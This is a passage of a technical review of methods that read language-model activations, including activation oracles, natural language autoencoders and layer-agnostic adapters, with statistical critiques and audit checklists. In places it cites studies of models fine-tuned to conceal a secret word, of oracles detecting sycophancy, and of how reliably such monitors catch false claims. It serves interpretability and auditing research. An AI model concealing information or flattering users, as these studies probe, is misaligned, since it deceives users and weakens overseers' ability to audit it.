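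The inflation also differs between methods. A description with a true hit rate of 98% can gain at most two percentage points from luck. Mediocre descriptions gain the most, so reporting the best score makes good and bad methods look more alike than they are.

Pepper and colleagues fix this by scoring all the candidates once, picking the winner, discarding its score, and scoring it again on freshly generated texts. In the example, the second score averages 50%, as it should. Selection still helps when some candidates really are better, but the winner's score no longer includes luck from the first round.

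They don't rescore coverage because they consider it less sensitive to this problem. Retrieval has no scoring noise, since a description always gets the same rank, but picking the best of six still requires knowing the answer.

### Text inversion

Karvonen and colleagues trained their Activation Oracles largely to predict nearby text, so an oracle can answer many questions by reconstructing the text and then reasoning about it as any language model would. This is called text inversion. The answer may well be true, but a user who already has the text learns nothing new from it.

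Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, tested whether an oracle's descriptions reflect more than the tokens by keeping the tokens the same while changing the information given to the model. They gave Qwen3-32B pairs of problems, one complete and one with something missing, such as the dimensions of a swimming pool. They found 54 neutral fragments, like "That means we only need to", that occurred in the model's reasoning about both versions. The oracle classified the two versions identically in 53 cases. It never identified the missing information, and 59% of the time it described a complete problem as missing something.

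This is fairly damning if the activations at those few tokens encode the difference between the two versions. A linear probe trained to tell the versions apart would have helped check that.

In another test, they edited the model's earlier reasoning so that it would change course for a different reason, without altering the tokens the oracle read. In one case, the model had verified 17 × 23 = 391 with an algebraic identity, and the edited version checked the last digit instead. The oracle's answer changed from algebra to digits, but the words "units digit" appeared right before the tokens it read. Across 15 edited transcripts, every correct update repeated a nearby keyword.

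Comparisons with text-only models give similar results. The oracle gave a correct and specific answer about 10% of the time when asked why Qwen was about to backtrack. Removing the cases that a language model could answer from the preceding text left about 5%.

The oracle can also answer from what it learned in training. The conference version, *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, treats this as a separate confound. When Jakkli and colleagues asked about topics that Qwen censors, such as Tiananmen Square, the oracle revealed more without activations than with them. Its fine-tuning had apparently loosened the censorship, so a revealing answer was not evidence of what the activations contained.

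A reader can pass this kind of test. In *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three versions of each of four base models to conceal the word "moon", "ship" or "snow". They gave every version the same prompts and had an unmodified natural language autoencoder describe the activations at every position. It named the model's own secret word at 12–25% of positions and another version's word at no more than 2.8%. The text was identical, so reconstructing it can't explain the difference. This doesn't contradict the earlier failures, because a word trained into the weights may be easier to read than a gap in an arithmetic problem, and the readers also differ.

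### Vagueness, hallucination and the replies

Jakkli and colleagues also found the oracles frustrating to use. A language model judge rated 49.4% of their answers as vague or generic, and the specific details they gave were often wrong. When asked to predict the answers to arithmetic problems, the oracle repeatedly answered 10 and 12, even when the right answer was −8369.

*Building Better Activation Oracles* responds partly with a better measure, AUROC (often just AUC), which depends only on how an oracle's probabilities rank the cases. Oracles based on Qwen tend to answer "No" to everything. Suppose an oracle gives "Yes" a probability of 30% when the model is flattering the user and 10% when it isn't. It will answer "No" every time and be right on half of a balanced test, but its AUC will be 1.0 because its probabilities separate the two cases perfectly. On a test for sycophancy, the paper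 reports an accuracy of 0.50 for the original oracle but an AUC of 0.83.

This addresses only part of the complaint, because Jakkli and colleagues had already reported AUCs of 0.60 for detecting sycophancy and 0.55 for predicting which answer the model was about to give. The sycophancy figure came from only 20 prompts, so its standard error is probably around 0.13, and it is hard to say how much the two papers disagree.

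The amount of input matters too. On a backtracking task, the original oracle averaged 1.26 out of 5 when it received only the last activation, and 2.10 when it received the last 50. The second score was higher than Qwen3-8B's with the full text. The oracle may be able to reconstruct more of the text from more activations, but that can't easily explain why it did better than a model that had all of the text.

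To reduce hallucination, the paper recommends sampling ten answers and keeping an answer only if at least 80% of the samples agree on it. In a task where the oracle has to name a secret word, this raised the share of correct answers from 46.6% to 94.3%, but only 19.4% of the items still had an answer. Out of 100 items, the oracle would go from about 47 right and 53 wrong to 18 right and 1 wrong. This is often a good tradeoff for an auditor. However, the filter doesn't catch consistent errors, such as answering 12 every time, because the samples still agree.

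On AObench, the full training recipe also raised the overall score from 0.244 to 0.435 and the vagueness score, where higher is better, from 0.076 to 0.205. Training on more specific questions initially led to more countable hallucinations, since a specific claim has more ways to be wrong. According to the paper, its judges are noisy and some scores depend on how the question is phrased.

### Descriptions that identify without explaining

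A natural language autoencoder seems to offer a check that works on any activation. If its second model can rebuild the activation from the description, the description must contain a lot of information about the activation.

The raw similarity needs a correction first, because activations from unrelated texts already resemble one another. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) measures the average cosine between reconstructions and mismatched activations, and rescales:

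corrected score = (cosine − floor) / (1 − floor)

If the floor is 0.6, rescaling turns a cosine of 0.9 into 0.75 and a cosine of 0.6 into 0. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) instead subtracts the mean activation from both vectors before comparing them. Its model learns to write texts whose activations match a given one. The model beat a search of 10 million tokens for the closest match in 12 of 21 unfamiliar languages and subject areas, so a plain search is a worthwhile baseline.

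Even a corrected score doesn't show that a description is true. Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that reconstructing an activation only requires enough information to identify it. A description can contain that information and still be wrong about what the activation represents, just as you can find someone in a crowd from a description that gets their job wrong.

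*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tested this on one released autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B, ranking descriptions by how closely their reconstructions matched the true activation. The right description ranked above those from other conversations in all 320 comparisons. It ranked above copies of itself with one false claim, such as "copyright" in place of "trademark", only 60.2% of the time. With 35 conversations, the 95% interval for that rate runs from 47% to 73%, so the result could be chance.

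The reconstructed activation is typically about 22 degrees from the true one. Substituting another conversation's description adds almost 24 degrees to that error, but a single false claim adds only 0.06 degrees, so the training reward barely changes when a detail is wrong. This insensitivity doesn't seem to come from a private code between the two models, since the reconstruction got only slightly worse when an outside model reworded the description.

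The experiment treats the autoencoder's own description as true, which is questionable for a method known to hallucinate. The false claims are also only about the conversation, so a person with the transcript could spot "copyright" immediately. Nobody has run this test on claims about what the model intends, which an auditor can't look up.

In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) found that longer training on reconstruction makes descriptions more useful for predicting a model's behaviour but also adds more unsupported claims. They therefore score descriptions separately on usefulness, whether their claims are supported, and writing quality. They also report that training descriptions to distinguish between whole distributions of activations keeps the gain in usefulness and limits the growth in unsupported claims.

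*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* tracks several auditing tests during training. Results on all of them improve in the first 100 steps, but the autoencoder then gets worse at revealing how Qwen3-8B solved a maths problem and when a book was written, even though reconstruction keeps improving. Adding a brief final phase that rewards true claims and penalises false ones made the descriptions more accurate. Applying the same rewards and penalties throughout training made them vague and full of hedges. A builder who reports fewer hallucinations should therefore also report how vague the descriptions are.

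In the same paper's text-only comparison, Qwen3-8B guessed an author's age or native language more accurately from descriptions of its activations than from the text, so the descriptions contained information missing from its text-only guesses. But Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model, did much better than Qwen from the text alone. An auditor with access to such a model may have little need for the descriptions on this task.

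Intervention is a more independent check. If a description claims that the model plans to rhyme with "rabbit", researchers can change the activation and see whether the rhyme changes. Šekrst and Geld discuss an experiment on Claude in which researchers edited the description to say "mouse", reconstructed activations from both versions, and steered the model with the difference. The model then ended the line with "mouse" about half the time. This shows that the direction affects the output, but it doesn't settle whether "plan" is the right word for what the direction represents.

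A description's failure to mention a concept is weaker evidence than any of the above. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* describes fine-tuned oracles that confidently miss a particular concept, even though a linear probe can still find it in the oracle's own middle layers. It is worth at least trying a probe before concluding that an activation lacks a concept.

### A checklist

For any reader:

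- Run it on a zero vector, on unrelated activations and with no activation at all. Anything it writes there is its default and shouldn't count as a finding.
- Give a strong language model the text alone and ask it the same question.
- Find cases with identical tokens but a different model state, and check that the answers differ.
- Train a probe on the same activations and test it on held-out data, to see whether the information is there to read.
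- Report the score of a single description if users won't be able to tell which of several is best.
- Count vague answers and false claims separately.

For SAE features:

- Score each feature with descriptions of other features, to find out how many hits come for free.
- Compare against paraphrases of the training descriptions, with the same number of candidates for each method.
- Rescore the selected description on new texts.
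- Give the hit rate and the F1 of the same description.

For ordinary activations:

- Correct similarity scores for what mismatched activations would get.
- Include the closest match from a plain search of a large collection of texts.
- Test the description against copies that contain one false claim.
- Change the activation, and see whether the model's behaviour changes as the description implies.

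## Testing whether the reader needs the layer label

A description can pass all of these checks and still be worse than one from a reader given the layer label. Measuring how much the label helps requires comparing readers with and without it. Pepper and colleagues ran the most direct comparison so far, on the Llama Scope features of Llama-3.1-8B.

### One adapter against 32

The test compared 32 scalar affine adapters, each trained on the features of a single layer, with one adapter trained on the features of all layers. Each layer-specific adapter described features from its own layer. The pooled adapter described features from every layer and never received the layer label.

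| Adapter | Hit rate | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained injection | 41.0% | 70.2% |
| 32 layer-specific adapters | 64.7% | 89.2% |
| One pooled adapter | 65.7% | 89.4% |

Layer information gave no advantage. The pooled adapter even had a slightly higher hit rate (p = 0.0002, which implies a 95% interval of roughly 0.5 to 1.5 points for the difference). The difference in coverage is too small to be meaningful. The result surprised Pepper and colleagues, who conclude that an adapter doesn't need information about which layer an activation comes from.

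The evidence that the pooled and layer-specific adapters perform about equally is stronger than the evidence for the one-point difference between them. The p-value accounts for chance in which features were tested, but not in training. A second pooled adapter trained with a different random seed might score a little higher or lower, and the paper lists only one seed. Chance in training matters less for the layer-specific adapters because their score is an average over 32 training runs.

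The scores are also inflated, so they can only be compared with one another. Untrained injection scores 41.0% here but 30.1% in the paper's main comparison on Llama Scope. The main comparison covers only layer 19, which may explain part of the difference. The rest probably comes from picking the description with the highest noisy score and reporting that same score, which the main comparison avoids by rescoring the winning description. This should inflate the scores of both kinds of adapter about equally, since they are so close, but the inflation could easily differ by one point, which rescoring the winners would reveal.

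An average over 32 layers could also hide large differences between layers. If the pooled adapter were 11 points better on half of the layers and 9 points worse on the other half, its average would still be one point higher. Pepper and colleagues plot both kinds of adapter layer by layer and think the plot agrees with the averages. But they report a significance test only for the average, so the plot shouldn't be used to argue that pooling helps or hurts at any one layer.

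A bigger limitation is that the layer-specific adapters could gain very little from training on a single layer. A scalar affine adapter can't rotate a vector, so one trained only on layer 5 can learn only a scale and a bias that suit that layer. The experiment therefore shows that a separate scale and bias for each layer don't help, but it doesn't test whether a separate rotation would.

There is some evidence that it might not be, at least at layer 19. Adding a low-rank term to the scalar affine adapter lowered its loss there but didn't raise its hit rate, which was 44.6% with the term and 46.1% without. Late layers could be different, since their vectors have had more layers in which to drift from the form the model takes as input.

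All of these tests use SAE decoder vectors. Ordinary activations mix many features together, so a tie on decoder vectors doesn't guarantee a tie on ordinary activations.

### The pooled Qwen adapters

Pepper and colleagues trained one full-rank adapter for each of four sizes of Qwen-2.5, using topic vectors pooled from the middle half of the layers. They measured recall@100 on held-out topics using a single description at the training scale, and averaged the results over the same layers.

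The comparison here is not with layer-specific adapters but with the "Taboo" baseline, the rough ceiling that comes from prompting the model to describe each topic without using its name. On their project page, Pepper and colleagues give the exact values:

| Model | Layers pooled | Pooled adapter | Taboo baseline | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 14 | 74.4% | 93.4% | 19 |
| 14B | 24 | 77.2% | 97.6% | 20 |
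| 32B | 32 | 81.4% | 97.6% | 16 |
| 72B | 40 | 84.8% | 97.7% | 13 |

Untrained injection stays below 2% at every size. The adapters improve with each increase in size, while the baseline stops improving after 14B. The gap narrows only from 14B onwards.

Larger models also get larger adapters, so some of the improvement may come from the adapter rather than the model. The adapter for the 72B model has 67 million parameters. Comparing the 14B and 32B models helps control for this, because both have 5,120 dimensions and therefore adapters of the same size, about 26 million parameters. Recall was still four points higher for the 32B model.

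Pepper and colleagues write that these adapters "definitively" confirm the cross-layer result for adapters with millions of parameters. They do confirm that one such adapter can describe vectors from up to 40 layers. But the experiment has no layer-specific Qwen adapters, so it can't show that pooling costs nothing. If an adapter for a single layer of the 7B model had reached 90%, the pooled adapter's 74.4% would look like a considerable sacrifice. (The paper does give a recall@100 of 95.2% for a full-rank adapter on the 7B model, but that figure takes the best of six descriptions, so it can't fill the gap.)

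The missing comparison on Qwen would be more informative than the one on Llama. Scalar affine adapters work badly on Qwen, so a separate full matrix for each layer would have room to improve on a shared one.

Each adapter covers all the pooled layers but does better on some than on others. The best layer is at 63–73% depth for three of the models, but at 38% (layer 24 of 64) for the 32B model. The 32B model has higher average recall@1 than the 14B model but lower recall@1 at its best layer (32.3% versus 39.9%), so its recall must be flatter across layers. The 14B model's average must be at least 7.6 points below its peak, because it is lower than the 32B model's average, which can't exceed 32.3%.

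Pepper and colleagues offer two explanations for the odd result. The adapters are the same size, so the larger model gets no extra capacity. Its additional layers may also mostly refine the output, which would leave the topic clearest at an earlier depth. Equal capacity could explain why the 32B model does not improve, but not so easily why it gets worse.

One matrix has to serve 32 layers, so a third possibility is that the compromise happens to suit layer 24. The layer where a pooled reader works best need not be the layer where the information is clearest. Training a separate adapter on each layer would distinguish the two. The pool also stops at 75% depth, just past the peak at 73%, so a later layer might have been better still.

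### Leaks and unfair advantages

A reader may still use layer information when it isn't given the layer label, and comparing it with layer-specific readers may still be unfair. Four problems are worth checking for, and how much each one matters depends heavily on the size of the adapter. The pooled Llama adapter has 4,097 parameters, which makes it about as safe from these problems as a trained reader can be.

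**Vector length.** Pepper and colleagues remove this clue to the layer by scaling every vector to length 1.

With a scalar affine adapter, leaving in the vector's length would probably do more harm than good. The adapter can't use length to identify the layer, but a longer vector has the same effect as a larger injection scale. For the adapter trained on descriptions in capital letters, the hit rate was 13% at half the training scale, 43% at about twice that scale, and 25% at 5.5 times. Raw lengths would give different layers different effective scales, and therefore different hit rates.

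**Layer means.** The Qwen adapters work only on vectors from which the user has subtracted the right layer's mean, as the model card from agencyenterprise explains. One can see what this does by writing μ_ℓ for the mean at layer ℓ and ignoring the scaling to length 1:

f(h − μ_ℓ) = W(h − μ_ℓ) + b = Wh + (b − Wμ_ℓ)

The term in brackets is a bias that depends on the layer, so the whole procedure is equivalent to applying one matrix for all layers and adding a bias selected by the layer label. For the 72B model, the 40 means contain 327,680 numbers in total.

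This leak would matter most for a small adapter. A scalar affine adapter has only one bias, and subtracting layer means would in effect give it 32. But the leak doesn't affect the Llama comparison, which uses SAE decoder vectors.

Subtracting a single mean for all layers would leave each layer's offset in the vectors, and the harm from that also depends on the adapter. If the offset is three times as long as the part of the vector that represents the topic, and at right angles to it, the topic part has a length of 1/√10 ≈ 0.32 after the vector is scaled to length 1. Two vectors from that layer with unrelated topics then have a cosine similarity of 0.9. A full matrix could learn to remove the offsets, since those from 40 layers span at most 40 of the 8,192 dimensions, but a scalar affine adapter would have to pass them on to the model along with the topic.

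A simpler fix might be to guess the layer by finding the layer mean closest to the raw activation, then subtract that mean and continue as before. This would work on an activation of unknown depth without retraining, and a guess that is off by one layer may not do much damage.

The pooled adapter may have had more training data than the layer-specific ones. If Pepper and colleagues used every Llama Scope feature in this comparison, the pooled adapter trained on about a million vectors and each layer-specific adapter on about 32,000. With batches of 256, one pass through the data would take about 4,000 updates for the pooled adapter and 125 for each of the others. They don't say whether they matched the number of vectors or updates.

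An adapter this small probably gains little from the extra data. One layer already provides roughly the 20,000 to 30,000 vectors after which returns diminished on the Goodfire features. The scalar affine adapter also had almost no gap between training and validation loss at layer 19, so there was little overfitting for more data to reduce. The extra data might add a point or so, which is enough to explain the pooled adapter's lead but not enough to hide a clear win for the layer-specific adapters.

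Matching the data is easy. One can train the pooled adapter on 1,000 features from each layer, for the same number of updates as a layer-specific adapter. The layer sweep in *Building Better Activation Oracles* is a good example to follow, since every run used 50 million tokens and the results are averaged over three random seeds.

**Near-copies at adjacent layers.** SAEs for neighbouring layers probably learn many of the same features. Suppose the test set contains the layer 19 feature for event listeners, and the training set contains a layer 18 feature with almost the same direction and description. The pooled adapter has then trained on nearly the same example it is tested on, while the adapter for layer 19 hasn't. Pepper and colleagues don't describe a check for this.

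Near-copies can only help an adapter that memorises, which a scalar affine adapter can't do but a full matrix can. If a full matrix has memorised an output for a vector h, a near-copy h + δ gets almost the same output, because

f(h + δ) = f(h) + Wδ

and Wδ is usually small when δ is. Anyone who repeats the Llama experiment with a larger adapter should therefore remove training features that closely resemble a test feature at any layer. The Qwen experiment should be safe, provided that a held-out topic was held out at all layers at once, which is the natural reading of the paper.

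### Four tests

Comparing a pooled reader with layer-specific ones is one of four tests of whether the reader needs the layer label. The four tests support different claims, and published work covers some of them much more than others.

| Test | What it can show | Published examples |
|---|---|---|
| Compare a pooled reader with layer-specific readers | Whether one reader can replace many | Pepper and colleagues, with scalar affine adapters |
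| Train the same pooled reader with and without the layer label | Whether the label adds anything to the vector | None found |
| Train on some layers and test on others | Whether the reader works at depths absent from its training | Karvonen and colleagues, with the label in the prompt; *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, with probes |
| Train a classifier to guess the layer from the vector | Whether leaving out the label really hides the layer | None found |

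#### With and without the label

Training a pooled reader twice, once with the layer label and once without, changes only the label. Comparing a pooled reader with layer-specific readers changes two things, because each layer-specific reader has the layer information built in and is also trained on fewer layers.

For a scalar affine adapter, the two tests are close relatives. The most that a label could do is select a separate scale and bias for each layer, which amounts to having 32 adapters. To isolate the label, one could train this version on the pooled data:

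f(h, ℓ) = αh + b + e_ℓ

where e_ℓ is a learned correction for layer ℓ. This adapter has 135,169 parameters. Fixing every e_ℓ at zero gives back the ordinary pooled adapter, and both versions can train on exactly the same vectors. If the corrections don't improve the hit rate, the label isn't worth having for an adapter of this form.

Finding out whether an oracle needs the layer number requires training a second oracle without it. If an oracle's answers get worse when given false layer numbers, it has been using the label, but a reader may well learn to rely on a label it could have done without.

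*InversionView* (2024) would be another good candidate. It trains a small two-layer transformer to generate inputs that capture what an activation encodes. A single decoder serves every location of interest in the network and receives a learned embedding that identifies the location. In a character-counting task, its samples showed that an MLP amplified information about the count, and that the next layer kept the count but no longer encoded which character was being counted. Such conclusions compare two locations, so they depend on the decoder working about equally well at both. Retraining the decoder without the location embedding would show how much its performance depends on that embedding.

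Even if the two versions clearly tied, the reader without the label might have done as well by working out the layer from the vector.

#### Unseen layers

Testing a reader on layers absent from training is a good way to find out whether it has learned something general about the residual stream or only rules for each layer. But the result depends heavily on which layers are tested. The oracles did well at new depths between the trained ones but much worse at 0% and 10%, outside the trained range, so they may only be able to interpolate.

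Distance also matters for the preference probes, which transferred poorly between early and late layers. Their weight vectors fell into the same early and late groups at both token positions the paper examined, so the division isn't specific to one position.

Nobody seems to have held out whole layers when training a pooled adapter. Training on layers 0 to 15 and testing on layers 16 to 31, then doing the reverse, would be a much harder test than leaving out a single layer. The single-layer test would be a poor one because the adapter would almost certainly pass. Its scale and bias are fitted to a million vectors, and removing one thirty-second of them would hardly change either number.

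A still better option is to reuse the 32 layer-specific adapters and apply each one to the features of every layer. This needs no new training, and using only every fourth layer reduces the number of combinations from 1,024 to 64. If the adapter for layer 4 works as well on layer 24 as that layer's own adapter, pooling doesn't require a compromise between layers. If adapters transfer only to nearby layers but the pooled one works everywhere, it must have found a scale and bias that suit layers whose own best settings differ. The averages that Pepper and colleagues report are compatible with either result.

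The paper comes closest to this test in an experiment on two-step questions, which applies an adapter trained only on topic vectors from layer 19 to activations from all 32 layers. The experiment doesn't compare this adapter with ones trained on the other layers, so where the descriptions get worse, one can't tell whether the adapter has stopped working or the activation doesn't contain the answer.

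#### Guessing the layer

With 32 layers, random guessing is right 3.1% of the time, so a classifier accuracy well above that means the vectors contain information about their layer. The share of guesses within one or two layers of the truth is also worth reporting, because a reader that can place an activation around layer 20 already has most of the information in the label.

The classifier should get the vectors after any scaling and mean subtraction, and a linear classifier alone isn't enough. Suppose topics at one layer vary along the first axis, with vectors (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and topics at another layer vary along the second axis, with vectors (0, 1) and (0, −1). Both layers have a mean of zero, so logistic regression can't do better than chance. But the coordinate with the larger absolute value always identifies the layer, and a small neural network would learn this easily.

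Qwen's contrastive vectors could well behave like this, because subtracting the layer means removes the kind of difference that a linear classifier depends on. Scaling the vectors to length 1 afterwards may restore a little of that difference. If a linear classifier failed, that would therefore be very weak evidence about what a language model can infer from the same vectors.

If the classifier succeeds, the reader may or may not be using the layer information. One can check by removing that information and seeing whether the descriptions get worse. A difference in means is easy to remove by projecting out the directions that separate the layers. The control is to remove the same number of random directions, since any projection also removes some of the content the reader is supposed to describe.

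## Tracing an unstated concept through a model's layers

Each vector in the tests so far represents roughly one concept. An ordinary activation from the middle of a sentence mixes many, and an auditor may care about only one of them. For example, Llama-3.1-8B completes the prompt "The author of the novel The Republic was born in the city of" with "Athens". If it did this in two steps, it would first identify the author as Plato and then recall where Plato was born. "Plato" occurs in neither the prompt nor the answer, so a reader that finds it in the activations may be detecting an intermediate step. Pepper and colleagues call this unstated intermediate the bridge entity, and they looked for it across 500 prompts.

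### The experiment

The 500 prompts come from TwoHopFact, a dataset of two-step questions. Pepper and colleagues kept a question only if the model answered it correctly and also answered the first step (who wrote *The Republic*) correctly when asked it separately. The model had to reply immediately with just a name, so it couldn't write out its reasoning. The prompts are a random sample of the 5,546 questions that passed this filter.

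For each prompt, the adapter produced ten descriptions of the activation at each of 32 layers and 20 token positions, or 6,400 descriptions per prompt and 3.2 million across all prompts. The bridge counts as found if any of the 6,400 contains its name or an alias. Sampling several descriptions helps when an activation encodes more than one concept, since one description might name the book and another its author.

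The main adapter is a scalar affine one trained only on topic vectors from layer 19, so its training covered none of the model's other 31 layers. It applies the same learned scale and bias at every layer, and any success at layer 6 depends on the frozen model being able to interpret the adapter's output.

The adapter was trained on vectors with a mean subtracted, but the paper doesn't specify whether a mean was also subtracted from these activations. Subtracting a separate mean for each layer would require knowing which layer each activation came from.

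| Reader | Prompts where it found the bridge | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained injection | 282 of 500 | 56.4% |
| Adapter trained on SAE features | 332 of 500 | 66.4% |
| Adapter trained on topics | 455 of 500 | 91.0% |

Untrained injection found only two bridges that the topic adapter missed. Where both succeeded, 4.26% of the topic adapter's descriptions named the bridge (about 273 of 6,400), compared with 0.38% for untrained injection (about 24 of 6,400).

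The SAE-trained adapter is less dependable than its total suggests, because it missed 40 bridges that untrained injection found. Its descriptions often just name the current token, even in fairly late layers. Many SAE features represent individual tokens, so this adapter learned to describe tokens, whereas training on topic vectors taught the other adapter to ignore them.

### Where the bridge appears

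On their project page, Pepper and colleagues give the full results for one prompt. It has the same wording as the one about *The Republic*, except that the book is *Twenty Love Poems and a Song of Despair* and "country" replaces "city". The answer is Chile and the bridge is Pablo Neruda. These are some of the positions where the topic adapter found him:

| Position | First layer with any hit | First layer with at least 9 hits out of 10 |
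|---|---|---|
| End of "Poems" | 3 | 6 |
| End of "Despair" | 8 | 20 |
| "was" | 11 | 22 |
| Marker that opens the assistant's turn | 14 | 14 |
| Last position before the answer | 19 | 23 |

Neruda first appears at "Poems", before the model has processed the second half of the title, and appears at the later positions in this table only at deeper layers. The marker is the same token in every prompt, so any information there that is specific to this question must have come through attention. All ten descriptions at the marker mention Neruda at every layer from 14 to 26.

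The results also differ between adjacent words. At layer 10, all ten descriptions at the word "a" name Neruda, but no description at the next word, "Song", names him at any layer. Perhaps the descriptions there give the meaning of "Song" instead. A description that doesn't mention a concept is therefore weak evidence that the concept is absent at that position.

This prompt is an unusually good case, since about 12% of the topic adapter's descriptions name Neruda, compared with an average of 4.26% on the prompts where both methods succeeded.

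Averaged over all 500 prompts, the trained adapter found bridges across a wider range of layers and positions than untrained injection did. But the average depends on how prompts of different lengths are aligned. Pepper and colleagues set position 0 at the first token where more than 0.1% of descriptions name the bridge. Each position has 320 descriptions (ten samples for each of 32 layers), so a single hit (0.3%) is enough. By definition, there are no hits before position 0, so detection would appear to start abruptly there even if every hit were a lucky guess. The alignment doesn't create a similar jump between layers.

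### How many hits are lucky guesses?

As with coverage, more attempts mean more accidental hits, and here each prompt gets 6,400. If a wrong description happens to name the bridge with probability p, and the n descriptions are independent, the chance of at least one accidental hit is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Chance per description | 200 descriptions (one layer) | 6,400 descriptions (all layers) |
|---|---|---|
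| 0.01% | 2% | 47% |
| 0.05% | 10% | 96% |
| 0.1% | 18% | 99.8% |

So if one wrong description in 2,000 named the bridge, a reader that extracted nothing from the activations would beat the adapter's 91.0%.

The descriptions aren't independent, since ten samples from one activation tend to resemble each other. If they always agreed, there would be only 640 separate guesses per prompt, and the 96% would fall to 27%. The true figure also depends on which topics the adapter tends to name. An adapter that picked one of its 50,000 training topics uniformly at random would name the bridge by chance in about 12% of prompts. But Plato will come up far more often than a typical topic, because descriptions of Socrates or ancient Greece can mention him too. Some bridges are even easier to name by chance. One TwoHopFact question asks for the capital of the country where the video game *Rainbow Six Siege*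 originated, so its bridge is Canada. An adapter trained on encyclopedia topics will probably name countries often.

Untrained injection isn't an adequate control for this, because the topic adapter will produce the right name by chance more often. The adapter has learned to name people, places and works, while untrained injection often defines ordinary words, as when it described the event-listener feature as a small hill.

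A better control is to search the same descriptions for other questions' bridges, such as "Pablo Neruda" among the 6,400 descriptions for the prompt about *The Republic*, and "Plato" among those for the prompt about Neruda's poems. Swapping authors with authors and countries with countries would make the wrong names about as easy to guess as the right ones. The 91.0% would be impressive if the wrong names turned up in 20% of prompts, but would mean very little if they turned up in 85%. Pepper and colleagues don't report this control, though it needs no new descriptions.

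A related paper shows how to build a chance level into this kind of test. Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, look for unstated concepts such as "black hole" in a prompt whose answer is "event horizon". Their method, Concept Lens, proposes candidate phrases and ranks them against the activation. It counts as a success if the right phrase reaches the top ten at any layer in a band of middle layers, so it also gets several chances. For comparison, they shuffle the rankings at every layer and apply the same success rule, which gives random rankings just as many chances. The better version of Concept Lens succeeded on 54.5% of 2,400 prompts, averaged over five models. (It uses a separate matrix for each layer, so it isn't layer-agnostic.)

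Two of Pepper and colleagues' other results are harder to attribute to luck than the 91.0%. First, 4.26% of descriptions name the bridge, which is 85 times the 0.05% in the example, although this figure covers only prompts where untrained injection also succeeded. Second, the topic adapter found 73.0% of the bridges at its best single layer. If it had 200 descriptions per prompt there, each would need about a 0.65% chance of naming the bridge by accident to explain that result. Lucky guesses probably account for few of the hits overall, but they could account for a good part of the rise from 73.0% at one layer to 91.0% over all of them.

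### Could the reader have supplied the name?

The control with swapped names would miss names that the model adds from its own knowledge. For example, if an activation at "Republic" represents only the book, the model may still describe it as "the dialogue by Plato about justice", which counts as a hit. The filter makes such false hits more likely, because it keeps only questions where the model knows the first step, and the same model writes the descriptions. Gong and colleagues mention earlier evidence that familiar word associations can override the injected activation.

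The Neruda prompt may be an example. At the last word of the question, his name is absent through layer 30, then appears in seven out of ten descriptions at layer 31, just as the model should be about to write "Chile". A description such as "the country where Pablo Neruda was born" would include his name even if the activation did not represent him.

The cleanest fix is to use a fact that the model describing the activations wasn't trained on. One could fine-tune a copy of the model on who wrote some invented novels, give that copy the two-step questions, and have the original model describe the copy's activations. If the original names the right author, the name can't have come from its own training.

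The comparison with linear probes offers some evidence in the meantime. Pepper and colleagues compared their one adapter with 32 probes, one for each layer:

| | One adapter | 32 linear probes |
|---|---|---|
| All layers together | 91.0% | 85.6% |
| Best single layer | 73.0% | 67.0% |

A linear probe can't look up who wrote a book, so the 85.6% suggests that much of the information about the bridge is in the activations. This isn't conclusive, because the directions for Plato and his book may well be similar enough for a probe to confuse them. The pooled probe result, like the adapter's, also combines chances to succeed across layers.

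An adapter trained at one layer did at least as well as a set of probes with one for every layer, which is a striking result for layer-agnostic decoding. The size of its lead depends on how many of a probe's top candidates count as guesses, because the adapter gets ten sampled descriptions per activation while a probe gives the same scores every time. At the best layer, the adapter's six-point lead is 30 prompts out of 500, or about two standard errors if we treat the two results as independent. It would be safer to say that the adapter matches the probes than that it beats them.

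### Does the model use the bridge?

Even if "Plato" is in the activations, the model might not use it to reach "Athens". *The Republic* and Athens occur together in many texts, so the model could have learned a direct link from the book to the city. It could then represent "Plato" without using it to produce the answer. The filter doesn't exclude this, because a model that learned the direct link can also name the book's author.

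Models may be taking the shortcut on this dataset. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) reports that when models answer TwoHopFact questions correctly, their internal representations reflect a direct dependence of the answer on the subject. It reports the same for MuSiQue, another dataset of multi-step questions.

The order in which concepts appear offers a weak check, since a bridge that becomes readable only after the answer probably didn't produce it. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) applies the logit lens to a model trained on two-step questions. By layer 5, the bridge has a high probability at the position of the first relation (such as "author of"), and the second step comes later. A similar check on the Neruda prompt would involve searching the existing descriptions for "Chile". But even if Neruda appeared first, he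 could be a by-product that the model doesn't use to reach the answer.

To show use, one has to change the representation and see whether the answer changes. *Bridge Routing Heads* (2026) does this with attention heads, using three kinds of question:

- The first step alone, which asks for the bridge.
- The full two-step question, which doesn't mention the bridge.
- The second step alone, with the bridge given in the prompt.

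A head that carries the bridge should matter for the first two but not the third. To measure how much a head matters, the paper replaces its output with an average over 450 prompts. It then uses Patchscopes to check whether the activation at that head's layer encodes the bridge. For a Korean question about the capital of the tennis player Rod Laver's country, the Patchscopes description is "Australia". Replacing a head's output doesn't show what the head carried, so the description is also needed, though on its own it wouldn't show that the content mattered.

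*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) studies models that have learned a new fact, such as a person's new citizenship, and can state it, but still use the old fact to answer two-step questions. After ordinary fine-tuning, the activation for the bridge entity at layer 24 was closer to the new entity than to the old one in only 38% of questions. Overwriting only this activation with the original model's representation of the new entity raised Qwen2.5's scores on 213 such questions from 0.21–0.28 to 0.54–0.55. Inserting the old entity or an unrelated one gave at most 0.20, so the improvement depends on which entity is inserted, and the second step must use at least part of the inserted representation.

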